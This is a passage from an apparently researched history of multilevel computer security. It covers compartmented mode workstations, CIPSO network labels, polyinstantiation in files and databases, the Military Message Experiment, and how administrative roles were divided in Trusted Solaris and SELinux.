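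Release markings have to work the other way. If text that an ally may see is mixed with text that the ally may not see, the result must lose the marking. The manual calls such markings *inverse words*. A site represented each inverse word with a bit that was normally on, and the marking turned it off. When the workstation combined two labels, the bit stayed off only if both texts had the marking.

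The software allowed 256 classifications, 128 compartment bits and another 128 bits for markings. A sensitivity label therefore needed 17 bytes, one for the classification and sixteen for the compartments. *Recommendations and a Plan of Action for Standardized Security Labeling* (Ross, Welke and colleagues, 1995), written for the Pentagon, describes labels of the same length in Trusted Solaris, Sun's CMW.

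Information labels were less useful than the example suggests. The system could not tell which parts of the input a program had used, so it had to assume that everything the program had read might be in the output. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes the same problem in systems with floating access labels, where everything can easily end up in the highest compartment. Ross and colleagues call information labels a convenience for users. The database company Sybase did not support them in its secure product because it doubted their value.

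### Label stripes and the trusted path

A CMW displayed labels where programs could not forge them. In CMW+, a version of Unix from SecureWare that Ross and colleagues examined, the window manager (the program that draws the frames around windows) put a bar with both labels above each window. Ordinary programs could not change or remove this bar. Sun's Trusted Solaris 8 had a similar stripe above each title bar. The system also kept a *trusted stripe* permanently at the bottom of the screen, according to the user guide from Oracle, which later bought Sun.

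The trusted stripe could show a symbol indicating that the user was dealing with the TCB. This protection depended on users noticing when the symbol was missing. Sun told users of Trusted Extensions, the later add-on that replaced Trusted Solaris, to check for the symbol before typing and to treat its absence as a possible attack (*Performing Trusted Actions* (2009)). Users changed their passwords through a Trusted Path menu. They had to keep the pointer over the password box, or they might type the password into another window where someone else could see it.

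Trusted Solaris grouped windows into *workspaces*, each with its own label. According to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Label Administration*, a user's first workspace opened at the lowest label available to that user. The user could add workspaces and raise their labels up to the clearance for that session. An analyst could switch from Secret to Top Secret work with a click instead of logging in again.

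### Pasting from a high window into a low one

Copying text between windows moves information between programs, so a CMW had to apply the star property there too. If an analyst tried to copy a sentence from a Top Secret report into a Secret message, CMW+ handled the attempt as follows:

1. When she cut the text, the report program sent a request to the display server, the software that controlled the screen and keyboard.
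2. When she pasted it, the message program sent a request of its own.
3. The server forwarded the paste request to the window manager.
4. The window manager looked up the report program's sensitivity label, gave a special buffer the same label, and copied the text into the buffer.
5. It looked up the message program's sensitivity label and compared the two.
6. Secret does not dominate Top Secret, so it left the text in the buffer and the message stayed as it was.

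SGI's Trusted IRIX/CMW also blocked a paste unless the destination's label dominated the source's, according to *Chapter 3. Understanding System Access* of its user guide.

Under the rule, an analyst also needed a trusted subject to move even a harmless sentence out of a Top Secret document. *Multilevel Security* mentions a trusted word processor that helped analysts cut a Top Secret document down to Secret. CMWs also had to save and audit cuts and pastes between windows. A marketing manager at the database company Informix told Nextgov that requirements of this kind had produced some "very slow and bulky" systems.

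Pasting text from a lower level to a higher one was allowed but could still leak a little information downward. CMW+ fetched the text from the lower program only after the higher program requested it. A Trojan horse at Top Secret could presumably have made these requests in a pattern that a Secret program could recognize. Class B1 did not require vendors to search for covert channels like this one.

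### What the X server had to be trusted with

CMWs used the X Window System, the standard graphics software for Unix. An X server draws windows for the programs connected to it and passes them the user's keystrokes and mouse movements. The designers of X wanted programs to cooperate easily. Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues (2004) point out in *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* that an X server that receives a request for copied text cannot determine whether the user did anything to authorize the paste.

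The server handles every password typed into a window and everything the windows display, so a flaw in it could expose data at every level. On CMW+, the server and the window manager belonged to the trusted computing base (TCB). SecureWare changed the server to label each program's connection and each window, and to keep separate copies of shared objects for each sensitivity level so that programs at different levels could not use them to exchange data.

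To reduce the amount of trusted code, researchers at the defense contractor TRW built a prototype called TX, which they designed to meet the architectural requirements of class B3 (Epstein, McHugh and colleagues, 1993). A small trusted layer controlled the display, and a separate copy of the ordinary X functions ran at each level. As with the virtual machines on Digital's VAX kernel, an attacker who took over the Secret copy would not have gained access to Top Secret windows. According to Epstein's *Fifteen Years After TX*, users could see several classifications on one screen and paste from low windows into high ones.

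TX's developers aimed for 30,000 lines of trusted code. Shapiro and colleagues wrote a window system for EROS, a research operating system, in under 4,500 lines, and say that it was a tenth the size of predecessors such as TX. The comparison favors their system because it left drawing to the programs and did not yet enforce labels. Its label check was a placeholder that approved every request.

Shapiro and colleagues also complain that the CMW effort paid almost no attention to hostile programs within a single compartment. If a program displayed a fake password box and collected the password at the same label, the mandatory rules would not have prevented it, and only the trusted symbol could have warned the user.

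### Trusted Solaris and its users

Sun first sold its workstation system as SunOS CMW and later renamed it Trusted Solaris. A CMW divided the Unix superuser's power into separate *privileges*, each allowing one kind of exception to the rules. CMW+ had more than 30. Each program file had a minimum and a maximum set of privileges, stored as one bit per privilege.

The Sybase Secure SQL Server, a database that ran on Trusted Solaris, shows why this was useful. It served users at several levels from a single process, and Ross and colleagues list two privileges it needed to do so. One let it communicate with programs at different levels, and the other let it change its own label. An attacker who took over the server could still have leaked the database, but those two privileges would not have given him all the powers of a superuser.

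Sybase also reused the operating system's label functions. It stored a four-byte number with each row instead of Sun's 17-byte label and called Trusted Solaris to compare labels. It cached each result to avoid repeating the call for the same two labels.

Trusted Solaris was under evaluation in the United States in July 1995 but still had no American rating in September 1996. By then the DIA had stopped supporting CMWs, and Sun was preparing to reopen talks with the NSA. Sun had completed a European evaluation at a level equivalent to B1. The Air Force was evidently willing to buy Trusted Solaris without an American rating, since its workstation program already included the system.

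Sun charged $995 a copy in the United States and claimed to undercut competitors by as much as $2,000. It also claimed that customers could set up a workstation in about an hour, compared with three and a half hours for rival products. Nextgov names these users of the four CMWs then on sale in the American market:

| Product | Programs and users in September 1996 |
|---|---|
| Sun Trusted Solaris | Air Force Workstations and Common Hardware/Software programs |
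| Hewlett-Packard HP-UX CMW | Navy TAC-3 and TAC-4 computers; "hundreds" sold |
| Digital MLS+ | US Pacific Command |
| Santa Cruz Operation (SCO) CMW+ | Air Force airlift command system, 350 to 400 machines; F-22 maintenance, 100 copies; Defense Message System, 57 machines |

The counts come from vendors and contractors, and those for SCO total about 500 to 560 copies. SCO's largest user was the Air Mobility Command, whose predecessor, the Military Airlift Command, had wanted a multilevel system in 1970. According to SCO, the Air Mobility Command chose the product because it could run Windows 3.1 programs under a secure window system.

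Some CMWs served as guards or other specialized machines rather than as analysts' desktop workstations. The Defense Message System used its CMWs to issue the electronic credentials that identified the system's users. It had ordered another 600, and the contractor thought the Defense Department might eventually need 10,000. Another contractor, Trusted Computer Solutions, was building two or three servers on Trusted Solaris to connect networks of different classifications.

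### How a host labeled a packet

When a labeled machine sent data over a network, the receiving machine needed the label. The Internet Protocol (IP) already had two security options for the Defense Department. One, specified in *U.S. Department of Defense Security Options for the Internet Protocol* (Kent, 1991), gave a packet's classification in a single byte. StJohns of the Defense Department explained in a rival 1992 proposal that the original options had been designed for BLACKER, the military encryption system. Vendors that sold labeled systems to other customers wanted something more general.

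They developed the Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO) in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. IETF's *Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO 2.2)* (1992) defines the format, and much of its text came from Gary Winiger of Sun. The table shows the complete option for a packet labeled (Secret, {CRYPTO, NUCLEAR}). In this example, the network's administrators have assigned level 3 to Secret, category 2 to CRYPTO and category 15 to NUCLEAR.

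| Byte | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Option type (CIPSO) | 134 |
| 2 | Length of the whole option | 12 |
| 3–6 | Domain of interpretation | 7 |
| 7 | Tag type (categories as a bit map) | 1 |
| 8 | Length of the tag, from byte 7 onward | 6 |
| 9 | Filler | 0 |
| 10 | Level | 3 |
| 11 | Categories 0 to 7 | 00100000 |
| 12 | Categories 8 to 15 | 00000001 |

An IP header can be at most 60 bytes long, and its fixed fields take up 20, so all the options in a packet must fit in 40 bytes. CIPSO uses ten of these before the first category, which leaves 30 bytes, or room for 240 categories at one bit each. If the packet carries any other option, there is room for fewer.

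Two other tag types allow category numbers up to 65,534. One lists each category in two bytes and has room for 15. The other lists up to seven ranges of consecutive categories. A packet may use only one of the three types, so a label with 16 scattered categories above 239 does not fit in any of them, and the sender has to discard the packet.

Trusted Solaris did not have this problem, because its 128 categories needed only 26 bytes in all. But Ross and colleagues list other labeled systems with far more categories, including AT&T's System V/MLS with 1,024 and IBM's MVS/ESA with 11,761. Administrators of those systems could create labels that worked on the machine but could not be sent over a CIPSO network.

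Administrators of CIPSO hosts also set a minimum and a maximum label for each network connection. A packet could leave only if its label dominated the minimum and the maximum dominated its label, and receiving hosts made a similar check. CIPSO had no signature or other proof of who had written the label, so receivers had to trust both the sending host and the network in between.

### Domains of interpretation

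The numbers in a CIPSO option can't be interpreted without a table that translates them into words. In the IETF draft's example, one group of computers uses level 5 for Unclassified and another uses level 1. Ross and colleagues describe a host that uses 5 for Top Secret. If it sent Top Secret data to a host that read 5 as Unclassified, the data would lose its protection.

The four-byte *domain of interpretation* prevents this by identifying the table that the sender used. A host that does not recognize the number discards the packet. The organization that runs a domain distributes the table to its own hosts and may keep it secret from everyone else, since compartment names can themselves be sensitive. A gateway between two domains has to hold both tables and rewrite the label on each packet.

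### Hosts without labels

Most computers on a network did not support labels. A CIPSO host could accept their packets if the administrator assigned a default label to the network connection they used. MaxSix, a networking package that several vendors developed together, let administrators set defaults for each remote host. If an administrator assigned Secret to an ordinary file server, for example, the labeled host treated everything from that server as Secret.

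This worked if everything on the server was Secret or lower. Nothing in the packets could confirm that, so an administrator who chose too low a label could send classified data to people not cleared for it. Guards depend on the same kind of assignment when they give each network a label.

### What TSIX added

A remote server often needs to know who is making a request and what that person may do, as well as the label of the data. The vendors behind MaxSix, known as the Trusted Systems Interoperability Group, wrote a specification called TSIX for exchanging this information. Its messages could include:

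- the sensitivity and information labels
- the user's identity, and the identity used at login
- the user's group and session
- the privileges of the program making the request

TSIX sent these attributes with the messages two programs exchanged, so they did not have to fit into the 40 bytes of IP options. If an older router understood only the Defense Department's option, two MaxSix hosts could put a simple sensitivity label in each packet for the router and exchange the other attributes through TSIX.

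The receiving host had to trust the information it got from the sending host. An attacker who controlled one trusted host could presumably claim another user's identity or extra privileges on every host that accepted its messages. MaxSix let administrators limit the privileges that a server would use for a remote client, which reduced the potential damage. But each such connection still made one machine's security depend partly on another's TCB.

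### Why labeled networks were hard to connect

MaxSix supported six ways of labeling packets and three ways of exchanging attributes between programs, and only some combinations worked. For each remote host, an administrator had to enter the address, the permitted range of labels, the attributes the host had to send, and defaults for any that were missing. Both ends needed compatible settings and a common domain of interpretation.

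When the settings were wrong, packets were often lost without any error message. An IP host normally reports a problem by sending an error message back, but under CIPSO that message had to have the same label as the packet that caused it. The IETF draft acknowledges that if a host rejected a packet because it could not interpret the label, or because the label was out of range, it probably could not send the error message either.

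Routers work fastest with fixed-length headers, so CIPSO included a format for them that always took 20 bytes and allowed 80 categories. It did not require hosts to be able to produce this format, or routers to translate between domains. Ordinary routers tend to process packets with IP options slowly, and many networks discard such packets.

Vendors cooperated on labels for networks but used their own formats inside their machines, where the choice of format affected speed. CMW+ stored a 32-bit number that pointed to the full label, while Trusted Solaris stored 17 bytes. A Secret row in a Sybase database on a Sun workstation could therefore go through four formats on its way to a program on CMW+. Sites needed a correct table for every translation, but Ross and colleagues found that the Defense Department had no label registry to supply one.

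Network labels had no settled standard. StJohns meant his proposal to replace both CIPSO and the older military option. By 1995 the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology each had a labeling format that closely resembled CIPSO. CIPSO never became an official standard, and the IETF lists its 1992 draft as expired.

### What still runs

The expired draft nevertheless became the basis for labeled networking in Linux. Linux's NetLabel software connects the labels on packets to the kernel's mandatory access controls. The developer Paul Moore added the text of the IETF draft to the Linux source code in August 2006, fourteen years after the working group had finished it. The text is still in the kernel documentation, including in a branch of Linux 6.18.

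CIPSO works only with version 4 of the Internet Protocol. For version 6, StJohns and two co-authors published a similar option called CALIPSO in 2009, and NetLabel supports it as well. A version 6 option can hold up to 255 bytes of data, so CALIPSO has room for many more categories than CIPSO. It also includes a checksum that can reveal accidental damage to a label. But anyone who can alter the packet can recalculate the checksum, so the receiver still has to trust the network or protect the traffic separately.

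## Why did ordinary applications break under labels?

Programmers on ordinary systems assume that a file name refers to the same file for every program, and that a program can save changes to its user's files. Labels break both assumptions. According to *Multilevel Security*, most application software must be rewritten, or at least modified, to run on a multilevel system. Problems often arose in routine work, such as creating a scratch file or checking a license.

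### Two files with one name

Unix programs keep scratch files in a shared directory called /tmp. Creating a file adds a name to the directory, which counts as writing to it. If /tmp is Unclassified, a program running at Secret cannot create a file there. If /tmp is Secret, Unclassified programs cannot use it.

Suppose the designers make an exception and let every program add names to /tmp:

1. A Secret program creates a file called *agents*, which gets a Secret label.
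2. An Unclassified program tries to create a file with the same name.
3. If the system refuses, the Unclassified program learns that someone at a higher level has a file called *agents*.
4. If the system replaces the first file, an uncleared user has destroyed Secret data.

A Trojan horse could turn the refusal in step 3 into a covert channel. It could create files under some of eight prearranged names, and an Unclassified accomplice could then try all eight and read the pattern of refusals as one byte.

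The remaining choice is to keep both files. *Polyinstantiation* means keeping several objects with the same name and telling them apart by label. A *multilevel directory* does this for files. On Trusted Solaris, for example, /tmp contained a hidden subdirectory for each label in use, and the system silently redirected each program to the subdirectory that matched its label.

Linux has a modern equivalent called pam_namespace, a module that runs at login. The administrator lists the directories to duplicate, such as /tmp, and can request a separate copy for each combination of user and label. The module gives each session a private view of the file system in which the matching copy appears at /tmp, so programs can keep opening /tmp without being changed.

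When each level has its own copy of /tmp, programs at different levels can't use that directory to exchange data, even in the direction the label rules permit. A Secret program is allowed to read Unclassified files, for example, but it no longer finds them under /tmp.

### Two rows with one key

Databases have the same problem, but different directories cannot solve it because the point of a database is to have one record for each thing. *Multilevel Security* gives the example of a ship with a classified cargo. A Secret user has recorded that the ship is taking missiles to Iran. An Unclassified user cannot see this record, thinks the ship is empty, and enters a cargo of engine spares for Cyprus. Refusing the entry would reveal the hidden record, so the database keeps both:

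| Ship (key) | Cargo | Destination | Label of row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship 7 | Missiles | Iran | Secret |
| Ship 7 | Engine spares | Cyprus | Unclassified |

The Unclassified user sees only the second row, while the Secret user sees both and has to know which one is true. A program running at Secret that counts cargoes will count two for this ship unless its programmer allowed for the duplicate.

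In the American practice, the Secret user deliberately creates the second row by entering a *cover story* along with the real cargo, so that Unclassified users don't try to fill a ship that looks empty. But they may still act on the false information, for instance by adding a container of ammunition for Cyprus. In the British approach, the database returns "classified" when a user without the necessary clearance asks about the ship. This is easier to build and prevents such mistakes, but it reveals that there is something to hide, and nearly everyone ends up needing the highest clearance to get any work done.

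SeaView, a database design that SRI International and Gemini Computers developed in the late 1980s, applied polyinstantiation to individual cells, so one cell could hold different values at different labels. In a table of ships, for example, it identified a value by the ship's name, the label of the name and the label of the value itself. SeaView stored each multilevel table as several single-label tables, so the GEMSOS kernel could enforce the labels and most of the database software did not have to be trusted.

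In its original form, SeaView also required every combination of separately labeled cells to appear as a row. If a Secret user changed both the cargo and the destination of an Unclassified record, the result was:

| Ship | Cargo | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Ship 7 (Unclassified) | Engine spares (Unclassified) | Cyprus (Unclassified) |
| Ship 7 (Unclassified) | Engine spares (Unclassified) | Iran (Secret) |
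| Ship 7 (Unclassified) | Missiles (Secret) | Cyprus (Unclassified) |
| Ship 7 (Unclassified) | Missiles (Secret) | Iran (Secret) |

Nobody had entered the two middle rows. Sushil Jajodia and Ravi Sandhu, two database researchers, objected to these spurious combinations. Changing ten cells in this way would produce 2¹⁰ (1,024) rows for one ship.

### Programs that cannot write their own files

The third failure happens when a program runs at a higher level than the files it maintains. Suppose a user installs an editor while working at Unclassified and later starts it at Secret. The editor can read its settings file but cannot save changes to it or write to its log. Lock files fail for the same reason. A mail program that reads an Unclassified mailbox from Secret would normally create a lock file beside it to stop other programs from changing the mailbox. The system has to block this, because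 Unclassified programs could detect the lock appearing and disappearing.

On some systems, a process starts at a low label that rises as it reads more sensitive data, so an application can fail halfway through a task. *Multilevel Security* describes a process that has read files at (Secret, {CRYPTO}) and then opens one at (Top Secret, {DAFFODIL}). Its label becomes (Top Secret, {CRYPTO, DAFFODIL}), and it can no longer write to the temporary files it was using. Few programmers write code to handle this, because a program on an ordinary system seldom loses access to a file it is already using.

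The same textbook explains how this kind of relabeling can disable a license server, the program that checks how many people are using a commercial product. When a Secret user starts the product, it contacts the server. The server has now received Secret data, so the system raises the server's label and Unclassified users can no longer reach it. A site could run a second server, but that would violate the license terms. It could instead allow the product at only one level, or it could buy a server trusted to handle every level, which would restrict its choice of platform.

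An Unclassified program may send a record up to a Secret one, but the Secret program is not allowed to confirm that the record arrived. Ordinary network software usually waits for such a confirmation and sends the data again if none comes.

### The Military Message Experiment

The military tried label rules on a working headquarters staff in the late 1970s. Slow message delivery had worsened the crises over the USS *Liberty* and the USS *Pueblo*, and in 1975 the Pentagon ordered the development of techniques for secure interactive message systems. *Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) reports on the trial that followed at Pacific Command headquarters in Hawaii. From May 1977 to September 1979, members of the command's operations directorate used a program called SIGMA to read, file, draft and release messages.

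SIGMA, developed at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, ran on an insecure operating system, but its designers made it behave as though it ran on a security kernel. The experiment therefore tested how label rules affected users' work without anyone having to build a kernel.

One early design enforced the star property without exceptions. An officer who had received a Secret message could not use the automatic reply command to send an Unclassified answer, because the command copied the addresses, subject and references from the Secret message. After discussing this restriction with future users, the developers realized that the users would not accept it.

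Ames (1976), in *User Interface Multilevel Security Issues in a Transaction-Oriented Data Base Management System*, had worked through other cases for the same project. Suppose an officer wants every message with a certain word in its subject line. He has to run the search at his highest level to cover all his messages, so the list of results has that level too. If he wants to edit an Unclassified message on the list, the system must not pass the message's number down to the Unclassified editor, so he has to read the number off the screen and retype it at the lower level.

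Ames pointed out that this retyping already moves information downward, since a malicious program could send a signal through the officer by choosing which numbers to display. He therefore saw little extra harm in letting the system pass the number directly, as long as it sent only a small amount of data in a fixed format and recorded each transfer. He was right that the kind of leak is the same, but an automatic transfer is faster than a person typing, so the protection depends on the limits he proposed.

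Error handling was another problem. In several designs, an Unclassified process received the user's commands and started a classified process to carry them out. If the classified process could not interpret a command, it was not allowed to request clarification from the Unclassified process.

The developers solved these problems with a trusted process that could move information to a lower classification level. SIGMA gave each user this process, an Unclassified control process, and one process for each of three classified levels. The user had to press a confirmation key before the trusted process wrote anything to a lower level. Hermes, a competing message system from Bolt Beranek and Newman, had a similar component that *Hermes Security Design* (1979) calls the "trusted job".

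Wilson and colleagues interviewed users and found that few understood the security rules or the purpose of the confirmation key, and that most considered the key a nuisance. Many of the officers who were originally trained had moved to other posts. The rest worked in a Top Secret area and trusted the computer to protect classified data. A user who presses a key without knowing why is unlikely to catch a Trojan horse, although requiring a keystroke does limit how much the program can release.

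The researchers concluded that the restrictions were "tolerable" and did not make the system less useful. This result often bears on arguments about whether people can work under labels at all, but it applies only to the relaxed rules. Users had rejected the strict version before it was installed.

### A model based on messages

Experience with SIGMA and prototype multilevel systems led Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory to base the security model they published in 1984 on the application. It describes messages, message files and users' roles, whereas Bell and LaPadula's model describes only subjects and objects. It has an informal version that users can read and a formal version for developers.

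A message file in this model is a container, and each message in it keeps its own classification. A user can take a Confidential message out of a Secret file without downgrading it, unless the file is marked as requiring clearance for the whole container. If the system had protected only whole files, the same action would have violated the star property. Only a user with the downgrader role can lower a classification, and only a releaser can send a message out of the system.

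Heitmeyer and Cornwell (1985) extended the work to detailed designs in *Specifications for Three Members of the Military Message System (MMS) Family*. The approach made the rules match what officers did. However, a small kernel that compares labels on files cannot distinguish a message from a paragraph or a releaser from a clerk. Some of the message software therefore has to enforce the rules, which makes it part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

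### How each repair added trusted code

Most of the other repairs also enlarged the TCB:

| What broke | Usual repair | What had to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Shared names in /tmp | One directory per label | The code that redirects programs, and tools that clean up or back up every copy |
| Shared keys in a database | One row per label | The database server, if one process handles several levels |
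| License server | One server for all levels | The server |
| Replies and search results | Controlled transfer downward | The process that makes the transfer |
| Overclassified documents | Review and downgrading | The downgrading program and the display the reviewer relies on |

*Multilevel Security* calls the resulting growth of the trusted computing base "TCB bloat" and says it raises the cost of evaluation and reduces assurance. Although each addition is reasonable by itself, together they can recreate the large body of unverified code that the reference monitor was supposed to make harmless.

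John McLean attacked the mathematical guarantee itself, which Bell and LaPadula had based on every state being secure. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, argued that no definition based only on secure states could be adequate. His best-known example is an imaginary system called System Z. *Multilevel Security* describes a version of it that lets a user have any file temporarily declassified:

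1. *Plans* is Secret, and an Unclassified process has no access to it. The state is secure.
2. At a user's request, the system changes the label of *plans* to Unclassified. The state is still secure, because no process has an access that the labels forbid.
3. The Unclassified process reads *plans*. This too is secure, because the labels now match.

An uncleared user has read the plans even though every state passes the test. Bell objected that System Z relies on changing labels, which is not a valid operation in the model. McLean answered that nothing in the model explicitly ruled this out. Later versions of the model added a *tranquility property*. Its strong form prohibits any label change while the system is running, and its weak form prohibits only changes that violate a defined security policy.

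The strong form excludes System Z, but it also excludes the downgrading that users needed. The weak form permits downgrading, but somebody must define which changes are legitimate because the two original rules do not. Trusted subjects present the same problem, since the rules do not specify when a trusted process may copy a Secret paragraph into an Unclassified file. As with the Standard Mail Guard, each added trusted subject means that a proof about the kernel establishes less about the whole system.

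### Applications designed for labels

Cynthia Irvine of the Naval Postgraduate School was more optimistic. In *A Multilevel File System for High Assurance* (1995), she argued that developers should stop copying designs from unlabeled systems and build their applications around the security policy. Her example was GARNETS, a general-purpose file system that ran on the GEMSOS kernel as an ordinary untrusted program. Its designers rejected directories and files that mixed levels, because managing them would have required trusted subjects.

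GARNETS gave each label its own home and temporary directories, as multilevel directories do, but it created them without special privileges:

1. The first time anyone worked at a particular label, the TCB created one empty base object with that label.
2. A copy of GARNETS running at the same label built the directories it needed on that base.
3. Users connected the separate parts with links, each of which could contain a label as well as a path.

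Directories had to be created only on demand, because the Orange Book's suggested minimum allows 2⁶⁸ possible labels, and a directory for each would have filled any disk. The links let an Unclassified user keep a directory that appeared to contain Secret files. Creating a link wrote nothing at the higher level, and its target did not have to exist yet. Users still needed permission from GEMSOS to read a linked file.

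GARNETS also dealt with lock files by having no read locks, so a Secret program could read an Unclassified file without leaving any sign of it. Instead, each file had a version number. To change a file, a program had to submit the version number it got when it read the file, and GARNETS could reject the change if that number was out of date. Like Multics, GARNETS left a file's "last read" time unchanged when the reader was at a higher level than the file.

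Users with special authorization could still create real upgraded directories, like those on Multics. Deleting one required a trusted subject, but that subject needed access only to the two levels involved. Links made most such directories unnecessary.

Irvine had earlier written papers with GEMSOS developers, and she gives no performance measurements or examples of commercial programs running on GARNETS. But the design convincingly addresses the first and third failures, at least for software that someone is willing to adapt. The same approach could have helped the officers in Hawaii. Ames noted that a message system could keep a separate Unclassified copy of each formal message's header, so the reply command would never have to copy anything from the Secret text.

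Redesigning an application cannot remove the need to release information that really is in a classified file. Cryptosmith gives the example of "sensor to shooter" systems, which turn highly classified intelligence into orders for combat units whose radios may receive nothing above Secret. Their developers installed privileged programs that bypassed the label rules. This further weakened the defense community's interest in systems based on Bell-LaPadula, because the most important transfers no longer relied on the mechanism that had been so expensive to build and validate.

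## How was power divided among administrators?

Administrators, like trusted programs, could get around the label rules. They had to set users' clearances, label incoming tapes and install new versions of the kernel. On an ordinary Unix system, a single account, the superuser, can do all of this.

Suppose a superuser wants to pass the Secret file *plans* to a friend who has no clearance. She could change the file's label to Unclassified, or give the friend's account a Secret clearance. As in McLean's System Z, the friend could then read *plans* without breaking either Bell-LaPadula rule. The superuser could also replace the code that compares labels. With any of these methods, she could then delete the evidence from the audit trail.

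The Orange Book dealt with the division of power among administrators under the heading of *trusted facility management*, which covers the roles, commands and privileges that people use to configure and run a secure system. *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (Gligor, 1989), written for the NCSC, explains the requirements.

### What B2 and B3 required

Classes C1 to B1 had no requirements for trusted facility management. Vendors could therefore sell a B1 system that had labels and enforced both mandatory rules but gave one superuser complete control. Most completed evaluations of labeled products were at B1.

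At B2, a system had to support "separate operator and administrator functions". Operators start and stop the machine, mount tapes and disks, recover users' files after a crash and handle printed output. Administrators set clearances, decide which events to audit and maintain the trusted computing base (TCB). An operator may change the level of a tape drive, but only within a range that an administrator has set. The separation restricts only operators, since an administrator can always log in as an operator.

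B3 added a separate security administrator role. Administrative staff had to take "a distinct auditable action" to assume it, so the audit trail would show when they were using its powers. The role could include nonsecurity functions only if they were essential to the security work. A1 added no further division of roles. Gligor notes that there was no generally accepted formal model of administrative roles, so the requirement for a formal proof did not apply directly to this part of the system.

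According to Gligor, the main purpose of separating operators from administrators was to limit the damage from untrusted programs. If an administrator ran the text formatter from the earlier Trojan horse example, its hidden code could change labels. The system therefore had to stop administrators from running untrusted programs in their roles, and one solution was to give them a second, ordinary account for other work. Gligor claims only that the separation gave "some protection against malicious administrators".

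### Six roles

Gligor recommended a finer division than the Orange Book required:

| Role | Main powers |
|---|---|
| Security administrator | Sets passwords, clearances and label definitions; reclassifies files; labels imported data |
| Auditor | Chooses which events to record; manages and analyzes the audit trail; sets the delays that slow covert channels |
| Secure operator | Starts and stops the system; sets device levels within limits; mounts labeled tapes and disks |
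| System programmer | Installs, configures and repairs the TCB |
| Account administrator | Produces bills and usage statistics |
| Operator | Backs up users' files; measures performance; adjusts storage quotas |

The account administrator's billing reports had to have the highest label in the system, because classified information could leak through the amounts on users' bills.

Gligor suggested using the mandatory rules to help protect the audit trail, by giving it a label above every level used for data and authorizing only the auditor to work at that level. But the Orange Book let a site combine the roles of auditor and security administrator. Gligor pointed out that someone with both roles could misuse their authority and then erase the record of it.

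The system programmer was above everyone else. This role could change any part of the TCB, including the other roles' commands and the auditor's files. Some of its work took place before the audit software had loaded, so the system could not record it. Gligor proposed several precautions:

- confine the role to maintenance sessions
- do TCB work on a separate machine, or after removing users' data
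- have system programmers check each other's work
- refuse a system programmer's login unless a second one is also logging in

None of these was an Orange Book requirement.

### Creating a user with a clearance

Trusted Extensions, Sun's successor to Trusted Solaris, shows how two roles can share one task. Oracle describes an optional configuration in which neither the system administrator nor the security administrator can set up a user alone. If a new analyst needs a Secret clearance, the work goes as follows:

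1. The system administrator logs in under his own name, chooses his role from the trusted path menu and enters the role's password.
2. He creates the analyst's account, with a user name, a home directory and membership of the right groups. He has no authority to set a password or a clearance.
3. The security administrator logs in and assumes her role in the same way. She opens the account, sets a first password and gives it a Secret clearance. She could not have created the account herself.
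4. The analyst logs in and can work at labels up to Secret.

Several people may share a role and its password, so administrators have to log in under their own names for the audit trail to identify the person responsible. IBM's *Trusted AIX system management* describes the same division for the company's labeled Unix and calls it the "two-man rule". On that system, the security officer also decides which of the new user's actions are recorded.

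Each Trusted Extensions administrator can still do a good deal alone:

| | System administrator | Security administrator |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Can create it but not set its password or clearance | Cannot create it |
| Existing account | Can change its groups and home directory | Can change its password, clearance and audit settings |

These powers give the security administrator an obvious way around the two-person rule for creating users. She can take the account of someone on leave, raise its clearance, turn down its auditing, set a new password and log in as the owner. The system administrator has less power over labels, but by adding an accomplice to a group, he could give that person access to files within their clearance that only discretionary permissions had protected.

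The division also takes work to set up and is easy to undo. On Solaris, the security administrator can perform both halves of the task by default. To require two people, a site must copy three sets of rights, remove particular authorizations from the copies and assign the copies to the roles. It should then disable the originals, but upgrading Solaris restores them. Root and the primary administrator role can undo the arrangement, and a site can let one person assume several roles. IBM similarly warns that giving administrative roles unnecessary authorizations can expose the system to insider attacks.

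### Three divisions of the same work

Multics, Trusted Solaris and the multilevel SELinux policy in Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) divided administration differently. SELinux is the mandatory access control software in the Linux kernel.

| System | Everyday administration | Labels and clearances | Auditing | Who can override the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multics | Administrators and operators | Security officer | Unclear | Whoever maintains ring 0 |
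| Trusted Solaris | System administrator | Security administrator | Security administrator oversees it; system administrator carries it out | Primary administrator; root during installation |
| RHEL multilevel policy | *sysadm_r* | *secadm_r* | *auditadm_r* | *sysadm_r*, by default |

Multics relied most on trust in its staff. Its evaluators identified control of administrative roles as one of its gaps, and Van Vleck lists a defined security administrator role among the things it would have needed for B3. He says the design assumed a locked machine room, trained and trusted operators, and trusted engineers from the manufacturer. Multics also left downgrading to the site's security officer, whereas users of compartmented mode workstations in the 1990s had to handle it themselves.

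Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Administration Overview* describes a more careful division of power. Sites were not supposed to assign the root role to anyone after installation, and the primary administrator acted only when the security administrator lacked the necessary power. The security administrator could create new roles, but none more powerful than her own. A user in one role could not switch directly to another.

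Trusted Solaris had no separate auditor. According to Oracle, both main roles could work at every label in the system by default, so a system administrator, who could not give anyone a Top Secret clearance, could open a Top Secret workspace himself. Only discretionary permissions would have limited what he could read there.

RHEL's policy is the only one of the three that defines a role for each job, but before RHEL 5 shipped, its developers gave *sysadm_r* all the powers of the security administrator and the auditor. Knippers (2011) explains in the bug report *MLS policy roles are more separate than with RHEL5* that strict separation had made tasks such as adding users difficult. The boundary also seemed arbitrary, because a system administrator could change one part of a file's SELinux label but not its classification level.

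RHEL 6 restored the separation, and Knippers asked for the merged version back. The developer responsible for the bug at first refused. Another participant thought strict separation was worth having, although it made testing "really painful", and said he had often heard that multilevel security was not supposed to be user-friendly. Knippers replied that she was concerned about compatibility, because the change might break systems for RHEL 5 customers who used the policy. A third developer agreed with her, and Red Hat released the merged policy in May 2011.

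The current default is similar. According to Red Hat's *Separating system administration from security administration in MLS*, *sysadm_r* has the rights of *secadm_r* unless a site disables the policy module that joins them. SELinux then prevents the system administrator from re-enabling the module, even as root. This limits the traditional superuser, but the security administrator can still change the policy, so separating the roles moves control of the policy to a different person rather than dividing it.

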